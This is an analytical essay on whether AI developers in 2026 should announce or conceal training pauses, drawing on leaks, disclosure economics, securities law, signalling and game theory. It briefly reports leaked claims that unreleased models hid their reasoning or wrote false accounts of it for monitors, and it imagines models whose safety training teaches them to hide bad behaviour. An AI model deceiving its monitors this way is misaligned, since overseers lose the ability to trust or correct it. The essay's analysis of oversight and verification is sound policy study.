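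Opinions differed on why the companies paused. According to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), a pseudonymous commentator called Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, wondered whether the pauses were a success for the Pacing the Frontier letter. Roon also hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of anything. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, thought the pause was a good sign and could guide later cases. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the changes a good first step but wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

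Less friendly readers suspected a publicity stunt. Under StanislavKrym's post, one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and reached a natural gap before the next. Another replied that using such a public statement to hide racing ahead would be outrageous enough to prompt a whistleblower to come forward. Anthropic did make some changes that a natural gap would not explain. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that included alignment. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* offered a harsher explanation for the August pause: the company had looked at its training data and found it appalling.

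OpenAI responded to the November delay the same day with its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

The pauses got a mixed response in Washington. After the July incidents and the Astra delay, members of Congress stepped up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Condon reported that in the week of OpenAI's second pause, President Trump told reporters the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and meant to stay ahead. He had just agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers, so he accepted that there were dangers, but he didn't treat a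 leading company's pause as a reason for the country to slow down.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, ABC News reported. This is some evidence against the idea that investors always punish caution, but it is only one day's trading in a company that had been listed for less than two weeks. Some buyers may have liked the promise of safer models, and others may have taken the delay as a hint of how powerful the next model would be. It is impossible to tell from the share price alone which motive mattered more, or whether buyers were reacting to the delay at all.

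## Whether a pause can be kept secret

Anthropic's April 2026 freeze on its training environments stayed private until August, and OpenAI announced its two-week summer pause only after it had ended. Developers can therefore keep some stops quiet for weeks or months. But both stops were partial, and most of each company kept working as usual. Many more people would notice if the power-grid company halted the main training run for its next model.

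### Who would notice

| What gives the pause away | What it shows | Could a rival state see it? | Could the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who talk or resign | That something alarmed them, and sometimes what | Yes, by recruiting or befriending them | Only if they speak publicly or to reporters |
| Suppliers and data-centre owners | Idle machines and cancelled orders | Yes, if it has sources there or watches the sites | Rarely, and usually months later |
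| A missed release | That a model is late | Yes | Yes |
| A halt in publications | That a subject has become sensitive | Yes, if it tracks the researchers | In principle, but few people look |
| Spies and hacked accounts | Possibly everything, including the reason | Yes | No |

AI researchers have become quite willing to speak out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. The company's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Another researcher said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). Employees with these fears would probably welcome a pause and have little reason to expose it, but they might be more tempted to talk when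 the company decided to resume.

Plans for releases leak too. In September, three unnamed sources said Anthropic was considering launching a new model to counter OpenAI's Astra (The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026)). Outsiders who know roughly when to expect a model will notice if it doesn't appear. Customers would also notice missing products, and IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reported that Anthropic's November delay involved postponing some launches. But products are late for many ordinary reasons, so a late product is little evidence of a pause.

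Suppliers see more, and one of Anthropic's suppliers is a competitor. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, disclosed in its share prospectus that Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for exclusive use of a data centre in Memphis, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, from the investment site Augment. The data centre has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. A landlord can presumably see how much electricity a tenant uses, so xAI might notice if a large training run stopped. A state might use heat-sensing satellites to look for the drop in power use. The power-grid company could hide the drop by using the idle machines to serve customers. It would also have to keep its computing budget private, because such figures might reveal the absence of a training run, just as Charnock and colleagues worried they could reveal a new one.

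Flerov inferred an American bomb project from gaps in the physics journals. An AI pause of a few weeks would be harder to detect this way, because papers often appear months after the work.

A spy inside the company could report the pause, the capability and the reason for it. Secrecy would then work only against people without spies, as it did with the atomic bomb project, which Soviet spies had infiltrated.

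### The leak that revealed Claude Mythos

On 26 March 2026, twelve days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Fortune reported that the company had left a draft of the announcement on the open internet. In *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, Nolan (2026) explained that the system behind Anthropic's website made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. Anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve nearly 3,000 unpublished files without logging in. Anthropic blamed human error and closed access after Fortune contacted it.

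According to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), the draft gave rivals several facts that Anthropic had not yet published. Anthropic had finished training the model, which scored far higher than Opus 4.6 on programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The company thought the model was well ahead of every other at hacking and expected others to follow. The draft also placed it in a new tier, larger and more expensive than Opus. This was probably the most useful detail for a rival, because it suggested that making models bigger still improved them.

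Anthropic quickly confirmed that it was testing a model it considered a "step change". By the next day, two versions of the draft were reportedly circulating, identical except for the model's name (The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026)).

Rivals gained less than two weeks' notice of a planned announcement, too little to change how they trained their models. But a foreign intelligence service could have found the files before the researchers who alerted the public, and would have had no reason to tell anyone. Days later, Anthropic also accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*).

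Both leaks were accidents, so loyal staff are not enough to keep a pause secret. A company that paused in secret would probably still write a statement in case the news got out, and that document could leak too.

### What two dozen sources told Axios

On 24 November, people leaked information about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources on models far more powerful than anything the companies had released. The sources said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely.

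Rivals already knew that stronger models existed. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. In August, Anthropic had also described an unreleased "Model 2", according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its staff used the model heavily, and it had no plans to sell it. But Anthropic had called Model 2 a smaller advance than the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

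The sources also said that recent breakthroughs had shocked the companies' own researchers, and that the models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public, and even to stop training new ones. Mills's report contained no test scores or training methods.

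Rivals therefore learned more about the companies' difficulties than about how to match their models. A careful rival could check whether its own models' written reasoning was honest, while a less careful one might see a chance to win customers if the leaders stopped selling their best work. The sources were anonymous and may have had their own motives, but neither company denied the main claims in the replies Mills quoted. A leak about one secret can also lead a company to disclose another. Six days before Amodei's essay, Anthropic's spokesperson also mentioned that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

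### When silence counts as bad news

Outsiders also have to interpret a developer's silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed a similar problem, in which a seller knows more than buyers about a product's quality. They assumed that the seller can prove any claim at no cost, and that buyers know the seller has the information.

Suppose every developer has given its newest model a safety score from 0 (very dangerous) to 100 (harmless), with every score equally likely. A developer can't lie about its score but doesn't have to publish it, and it wants investors and regulators to think the model is as safe as possible. If everyone stayed silent, outsiders would assume the average, 50, so developers with higher scores would gain by publishing. Those still silent would then average 25, so developers with scores above 25 would publish too. This continues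 until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with outsiders assuming that any silent developer has a score of 0.

Ronald Dye explained in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) why unravelling often stops early. Outsiders may not know whether a company has anything to disclose. A company with no information can't easily prove that it has none, so it stays silent. A company with bad news can then stay silent too, because outsiders can't tell which kind of company it is.

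Suppose that only 750 of 1,000 developers have finished their safety tests. Unravelling now stops at a score of about 33:

- The 500 developers with higher scores publish them.
- Another 250 have scores below 33, averaging about 17, and stay silent.
- The other 250 have no results yet. Outsiders expect their models to average 50.

The silent developers together average about 33, so a developer with exactly that score gains nothing by publishing it. Half of the silent developers are hiding a poor result. In general, if a fraction *q* of developers have results, the cut-off is

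100 × √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*))

If 960 of the 1,000 developers have results, the cut-off falls to about 17. Only 200 then stay silent, and 160 of them (80%) are hiding results.

A secret pause is therefore easiest to hide when outsiders can't tell whether there is anything to announce. A private company that never discusses its schedule can hide a pause more easily than one that has told investors every quarter that its next model is on time, since the second would arouse suspicion if it suddenly refused to answer. Regular safety tests, and reports to regulators such as those SB 53 requires, also make outsiders more confident that a developer knows how dangerous its models are. A leak can have the same effect in a day. After reading Mills's report, people had good reason to think that Anthropic and OpenAI had more to disclose.

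However, competitors also see what frontier developers publish. A developer with a harmless model may keep its results private to avoid helping them, and Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling also stops when disclosure harms the firm that makes it. This developer's silence makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether another silent developer has paused.

### What a listed company must tell investors

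Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, but US law doesn't require a listed company to announce every important fact immediately. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), it held that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, though they can still sue if an omission makes something else the company said misleading.

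Most duties to speak cover only material facts, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. A six-week training delay could well qualify, since Amodei called it "very substantial" in the passage that StanislavKrym quoted. The main deadlines for a newly listed company are:

| Occasion | What it must disclose | When |
|---|---|---|
| Selling shares to the public | Required material facts, and any others needed to keep the prospectus from misleading | Before the sale |
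| Certain events, such as a material hack or the end of a major contract | The event | Usually within four business days |
| Quarterly report | Known uncertainties likely to affect results, and material changes in its risks | 45 days after the quarter ends |
| Annual report | Known uncertainties and the main risks | 90 days after the year ends |

A decision to delay training is not one of the events a company must disclose within four days. If the company paused because of a hack, it would have four days to disclose the hack after judging it material, unless the US attorney general postponed disclosure to protect national security or public safety. Otherwise, a material pause that began just after one report might stay out of the filings for about three months, or four and a half if it began in mid-November. Anthropic had already added its third-quarter results to its prospectus (Rijo, 2026,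 *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), so its next regular deadline is probably the annual report due at the end of March 2027. A delay that ended in January could be over before the company had to report it.

Nasdaq has stricter rules. A listed company must promptly disclose material information that could affect its share price, but it may delay if it can keep the matter confidential and disclosure would harm its legitimate business aims. If rumours or unusual trading suggest that the news has leaked, the company may have to make a statement.

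The company must also be careful about whom it tells in private. Regulation FD, a rule against tipping off selected investors, leaves it free to tell regulators or rivals. But some of Anthropic's suppliers may own its shares, since one class of its stock belongs mainly to "strategic business partners", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Those suppliers would have to promise confidentiality before Anthropic told them. Employees who know about a material pause can't lawfully trade shares until it is public, and the rest of the staff would realize from an unexpected trading ban that something had happened.

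Anthropic had less freedom to keep a pause secret while it was preparing to sell shares. In its filing of 26 October, it disclosed that it had delayed pretraining of a frontier model by more than a month to protect the weights against theft, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Anthropic gave no dates for the delay and didn't name the model. This may be the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, or an earlier one.

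The disclosure made headlines, including Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). But the ten takeaways in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) did not include it, although one was that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own. A company can satisfy the law with a short passage in a long filing that most of the public may never hear about, but rivals can pay people to read every page.

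A company can't safely hide a pause behind a general warning either. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors, according to *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (EconoTimes, 2026). Investors may sue a company that describes a delay as only a possibility when it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let a similar claim proceed against Google's parent company, which had discovered a privacy flaw and then told investors that its risks had not materially changed.

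### A leak compared with an announcement

Mythos leaked before Anthropic announced it on 7 April. The leaked draft was in Anthropic's own words, but Fortune decided when to publish it and presented the leak as a security lapse. Anthropic chose the timing of its own announcement, which revealed far more about the model's hacking than the draft had. A company that wants people to believe a warning often has to give more detail than a leak would contain.

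The November leak exposed things the companies might never have announced, such as models deceiving the people who monitored them. The companies could reply only in general terms unless they were willing to reveal more. Suppose someone leaked that the power-grid company had a model that could black out the whole country, when it could attack only one vendor's software. To correct the exaggeration, the company would have to disclose the model's limits, and attackers might work out which vendor it meant.

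Defenders also lose time when a secret leaks, because software vendors and attackers may hear of it on the same day. Before a planned announcement, the company can warn vendors and agree on what to publish.

The damage to trust depends on how the secret gets out. Outsiders who discover a hidden pause will doubt the company's honesty, but an accidental leak of a planned announcement is more likely to make them doubt its competence. That can still be serious, because a company that can't protect a draft announcement will find it harder to persuade people that its model weights are secure.

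### How long the secret would have to last

In the earlier example, the power-grid company's safety work takes six months, and announcing the pause at the start brings the nearest rival to the same capability four months sooner. If the news gets out partway through, the rival can save time only on the work it has left. Suppose the saving shrinks in proportion. A rival nine months behind would then finish after

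5 + 4*t*/9 months

if the secret lasts *t* months. The company needs this to be at least six, so the secret must last two and a quarter months. The same calculation for other leads gives:

| Lead over the nearest rival | How long the secret must last |
|---|---|
| 10 months or more | No secrecy needed |
| 9 months | 2¼ months |
| 8 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 5¼ months |
| 6 months | All 6 months |
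| Less than 6 months | Secrecy alone can't buy enough time |

Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On these figures, a company that paused for six months to do safety work would lose its lead over a close American rival even if it kept the pause secret. It might keep its lead over a Chinese developer, but only if the Chinese government has no spies in the company or doesn't share what they find with the developer.

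Secrecy looks more practical for a short pause. By the same arithmetic, if the safety work takes six weeks, the developer has a nine-week lead and a rival could save four weeks, the pause would need to stay secret for a little over two weeks. If 300 employees know about the pause and each has a 0.1% chance per week of revealing it, the chance of keeping it secret that long is about 51%. The chance of keeping it secret for two and a quarter months is about 5%. If only 50 people know, the chances are about 89% for the shorter period and 61% for the longer one.

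These figures are invented, but they suggest that secrecy is worth attempting for a pause of a few weeks, or for a longer one if a small group can keep the secret for at least two months. Telling only 50 people would also limit how many staff could work on the problem that caused the pause.

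## Whether others will believe a pause and join it

Most of the case for announcing a pause depends on how other developers respond. They may doubt that the danger is real or that the announcing developer has stopped. Even a rival that believes both may prefer to continue its own work.

### What a fake pause would cost

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 how an act that requires a sacrifice can inform people who would ignore words alone. In his example, employers can't tell which job applicants are able. If able people find university easier than others do, a degree can show ability even when the course teaches nothing useful, because the others wouldn't find it worth the effort. An announced pause can similarly show that a developer has reason to worry, if a developer with no such reason would lose more by stopping than it would gain from the publicity.

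Suppose a developer gains 3 units from the publicity of a pause and loses 1 for each week without training. A developer that has found no danger would gain 1 overall from a two-week pause and lose 2 from a five-week one, so it has no reason to fake a pause of more than three weeks. If a developer that has found a danger gains another 5 by avoiding an accident, it would be willing to pause for up to eight weeks. Outsiders who see a pause of between three and eight weeks can then conclude that the developer is worried.

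People can't conclude from a pause that a developer is worried if it had idle weeks anyway, perhaps because new chips were late. If the developer loses only 0.2 for each idle week, it gains from faking a pause of up to fifteen weeks, which is longer than a worried developer with busy machines would stop. To judge a pause, people therefore need to know what the developer would otherwise have done with its computers.

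The value of the publicity matters just as much. A company about to sell shares might value it at 30 rather than 3. It could then profit from a six-month fake pause even at the full cost of 1 a week, since 26 weeks would cost 26.

Critics have long suspected that AI companies' warnings are marketing, and in 2026 some connected them with Anthropic's share sale. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Karpf was willing to assume that Amodei's concern was genuine, and mainly questioned whether the industry should police itself. The suspicion is more plausible when a company calls for everyone to slow down than when it delays alone, because a leader that slows down alone loses some of its lead.

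Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. A forced pause, such as OpenAI's after the Hugging Face break-in, is weak evidence of what a company believes.

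Withholding Claude Mythos Preview was a stronger signal than warning about it, because Anthropic gave up sales. Still, one commenter on LessWrong thought politicians would have dismissed even that as arrogance or hype without other evidence. The commenter gave more weight to financial institutions with large security budgets and no model to sell, which had reportedly told the US Treasury that the model mattered.

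Anthropic's delay in November is harder to interpret, because its owners may have gained more from the jump in its share price than they lost from the delay. But the signal depends on what Anthropic expected beforehand, and it couldn't have been sure that investors would be pleased.

### A statement that leaves people asking why

In a fictional news report posted on LessWrong in spring 2026, Anthropic stops training new models and gives no date for restarting. The company says only that its safety techniques are "not yet adequate for models at this capability level". Anonymous employees offer conflicting explanations, and AI-related shares lose more than $800 billion in two days. Even so, five governments call for emergency negotiations and China's foreign ministry expresses deep concern.

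The most critical reader argued that such a vague statement would fail. This reader thought Anthropic would pause only if something specific had scared it, and that the pause would make the world safer only if other developers became scared too. A company that left journalists wondering why it had stopped would waste its chance to alarm other developers. The reader compared this with OpenAI's board, which fired Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" but didn't produce convincing evidence, and he was back within days.

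The story's author answered that it was meant to explore how the world would react to a pause, not to predict what a pause would look like. Another reader replied that the two questions can't be separated, because the reaction depends on the evidence. Without any evidence, this reader would have thought Anthropic was making an irrational decision.

That reader then imagined a more persuasive pause. Anthropic finds that its best model is misaligned and that its monitoring doesn't work on that model. The company spends weeks trying less drastic fixes, and they fail. It asks METR and Britain's AI Security Institute to review the evidence, and presents it to the other frontier developers through the Frontier Model Forum. Amodei waits until then to ask Congress to make every company pause. In this version, people who can judge the evidence see it before the public hears the conclusion, and some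 of them have nothing to gain from the pause.

Neither story is evidence of how real governments or investors would behave. Anthropic gave about as little explanation for its real delay in November, and investors didn't panic, but a delay of some weeks is very different from stopping indefinitely.

### Convincing a rival without teaching it

The evidence most likely to convince a rival may also help it build the dangerous model. If the power-grid company let a rival's engineers watch its model break into a copy of a real control system, the engineers would probably stop doubting the danger. They would also see which attack methods worked and how much human help the model needed. They would learn less from a written summary, but they could more easily dismiss it.

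The dilemma is milder when the company is worried about how its model behaves rather than what it can do. Suppose it found that its safety training taught models to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. It could publish a test for this, and rivals that ran it on their own models and got the same result wouldn't need to trust the company. Publishing a test of whether a model can attack power grids would be riskier because, as Shevlane and colleagues warned, other people can train a model on the test materials.

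Another way around the dilemma is to show the evidence to someone rivals trust and let that person publish only the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in order to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

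A rival that reads the assessment learns that Anthropic's progress has sped up, but not how. It also has to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence. METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an equally competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion.

METR has some credibility because it disagrees with Anthropic in public. An evaluator that never did so would add little to the company's own statements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

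States face a related choice when they decide whether to reveal a secret military capability. A state that reveals one may gain influence over an adversary, but the adversary can then start work on a defence. *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), by the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long, argues that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has others that could replace it and if the adversary would struggle to counter it. Part of the paper's evidence comes from American efforts to track Soviet submarines late in the Cold War.

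An AI developer that reveals a capability usually risks a rival copying it rather than countering it. A developer with several unannounced advances could show a rival one of them without losing its whole lead. A developer whose whole lead depends on a single training method has much more to lose, and would probably prefer to have an outside evaluator such as METR publish a conclusion instead.

### Inspectors who see enough but not too much

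Even a rival that accepts the danger may suspect that the developer is still training. Governments have the same worry about each other's weapons. Coe and Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. It has to reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promise, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no forbidden missiles may also learn where its defences are weak. If no form of inspection meets both conditions, states may keep arming even though an agreement would leave them all better off.

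The same problem can arise between AI companies. Suppose a rival will pause only if inspections have at least a 70% chance of catching a secret training run, and the paused developer will accept inspections only if they expose secrets worth no more than 5 units. Metering the developer's electricity would catch 40% of secret runs and expose secrets worth 1 unit. Opening its computer logs to the rival would catch 80% but expose secrets worth 8. The rival would reject the first check, and the developer would reject the second. If an independent inspector read the logs instead and reported only whether training had stopped, the chance of detection would stay at 80%, and the developer's expected loss from leaks might be only 2. The companies could then agree, provided they both trusted the inspector.

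It is hard to verify a pause by checking how a developer uses its computers, because a paused developer can keep its chips busy serving customers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a similar difficulty for states that want to limit military technology without giving up valuable civilian uses. An inspector might recognise pretraining by the heavy, steady traffic between thousands of chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot, because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it would for customers. To tell reinforcement learning from customer use, the inspector may have to look at what the model is doing, which would reveal more about the developer's methods.

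Embedded evaluators are the main attempt so far to solve this problem. In September, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic permanently, with the same access as its own risk-assessment teams (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He called such access the key to verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared it to how some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.

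Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started, and said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic also said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A rival would need that compute and training information to check a pause, so the rival has to rely on the evaluators.

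Anthropic gives METR access on fairly generous terms. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These limits are narrower than those on the November assessment, for which Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public.

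An evaluator's access to a developer affects how much a rival should believe its report that the developer has paused. Suppose the rival starts out 50% confident, and the evaluator would confirm a real pause 95% of the time. If the evaluator saw only what the developer chose to show, it might wrongly confirm a fake pause 60% of the time, and its report would raise the rival's confidence to 61%. If the evaluator worked inside the developer and made that mistake 5% of the time, its report would raise the rival's confidence to 95%.

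Anthropic's evaluators can reassure OpenAI about Anthropic, but they can't tell Anthropic what OpenAI is doing. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, could help with that. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed four layers of checks that the companies accepted:

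- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. On 3 December the White House said they had agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters.

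These auditors will check whether a company's safety controls work, not whether it has stopped training, although an auditor with good access would probably know if it had. Their reports go to the company's directors, and the terms Mascellino described don't entitle rivals to see them. The Accord is also voluntary, and no Chinese developer signed it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms in almost the same words. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the Accord could become more useful for pauses if they told their auditors to confirm any pause to the other signatories.

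### When a rival would want to join

Even when a rival is certain of both the danger and the pause, its response depends on whether it would rather join a pause or take advantage of one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused than if both raced. In an assurance game, each developer prefers to pause if the other does, but not to pause alone. The table gives invented values for one developer's result in each game.

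| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It races while the other pauses | 4 | 2 |
| It pauses while the other races | −2 | −2 |

Announcing a pause doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. A rival that believes the announcement gets a payoff of 3 if it joins and 4 if it races, so it races. In the assurance game, racing gets it only 2 and joining still gets it 3, so it joins if it believes the announcement.

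The rival still does better by pausing only if it is confident enough that the other developer has really paused. If it believes this with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from pausing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so pausing is better when *p* is above 75%. The embedded evaluator's report would meet that threshold, but a report from an evaluator who saw only what the company chose to show would not, because it left the rival 61% confident.

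The more rivals a developer has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will pause. Suppose a developer will pause only if it is 75% sure that all four of its rivals will. If each rival has an independent 90% chance of pausing, the chance that all four do is only about 66%, so the developer keeps going. A single rival that everyone distrusts can also keep the others from pausing.

A penalty for racing can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose a fine, or a contract of the kind that *Coordinated Pausing* proposes, lowers a developer's payoff from racing by 2. Racing against a paused rival is then worth only 2, less than the 3 from joining the pause, though a developer whose rival races would still race too. If the penalty is above 3, pausing is the better choice whatever the other developer does. In a prisoner's dilemma, an announcement may therefore be most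 useful if it persuades lawmakers to impose a penalty, even if it persuades no rival directly.

A LessWrong reader discussing the fictional pause suggested giving each chief executive a private button that meant "I'm not worried enough to pause alone, but I'm open to discussing it." If two or more pressed it, they would be put in touch. In an assurance game, this could reveal that several companies were waiting for each other, without any of them publishing what had alarmed it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that intended to race would also press the button, to find out who was worried.

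### What the companies asked of each other in 2026

Axios called the companies' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. Their own statements during the year are at least as consistent with an assurance game.

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Pausing alone is the worst result in both games, so this argument doesn't show which one Anthropic thought it was in.

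One LessWrong commenter noted that Anthropic's new policy still called for delays while the company was ahead. The commenter took this to mean that the company would wait until it had a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost its lead. A rival that knew this could end Anthropic's pause by catching up.

On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a verifiable pause, but it didn't ask anyone to pause yet. Critics complained that the call pleased worried people while committing Anthropic to nothing. Others replied that the option has to exist before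 anyone can use it. Their reply would hold in an assurance game, because a developer won't stop until it can check that the others have.

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July acknowledged that no company could reasonably slow down alone, given the "intense competitive pressure". Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, and he told reporters that pacing AI as it grew more capable was "in everyone's interest". If he believes OpenAI would be better off joining a slowdown than exploiting one, OpenAI is in an assurance game. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say this, since it would gain most if its rivals stopped and it didn't. Altman risked very little by making the statement, so rivals should give it little weight.

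In September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said some forms of coordination between companies were legally difficult and would need government support. Karpf reported that Altman and Elon Musk, who controls xAI, responded favourably.

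Amodei asked for less than a pause. He said that pacing did not mean halting training, and he hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In the assurance game, the best result is for everyone to pause, and he evidently doesn't think that is true today. His proposal fits the game better if the choice is between slowing down and going at full speed. Slowing down is also less risky to try first, because if nobody follows, a company that delays a model by six weeks loses much less than one that stops indefinitely.

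An agreement with China would be the hardest part. Coe and Vaynman found that arms control has been very rare, but an analysis in War on the Rocks argues that states have achieved it in both tense and calm times. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* adds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement possible, according to the New Books Network. These findings are about governments and weapons, but in an AI pause the US and Chinese governments would also have to control private companies, which use their chips for ordinary work.

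Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a rival's pause as the reason for any of the five major pauses they announced in 2026. That may mean announcements don't persuade rivals, or that the companies prefer not to admit they followed a competitor. Rivals have also had less than a week to respond to the latest pause, Anthropic's November delay.
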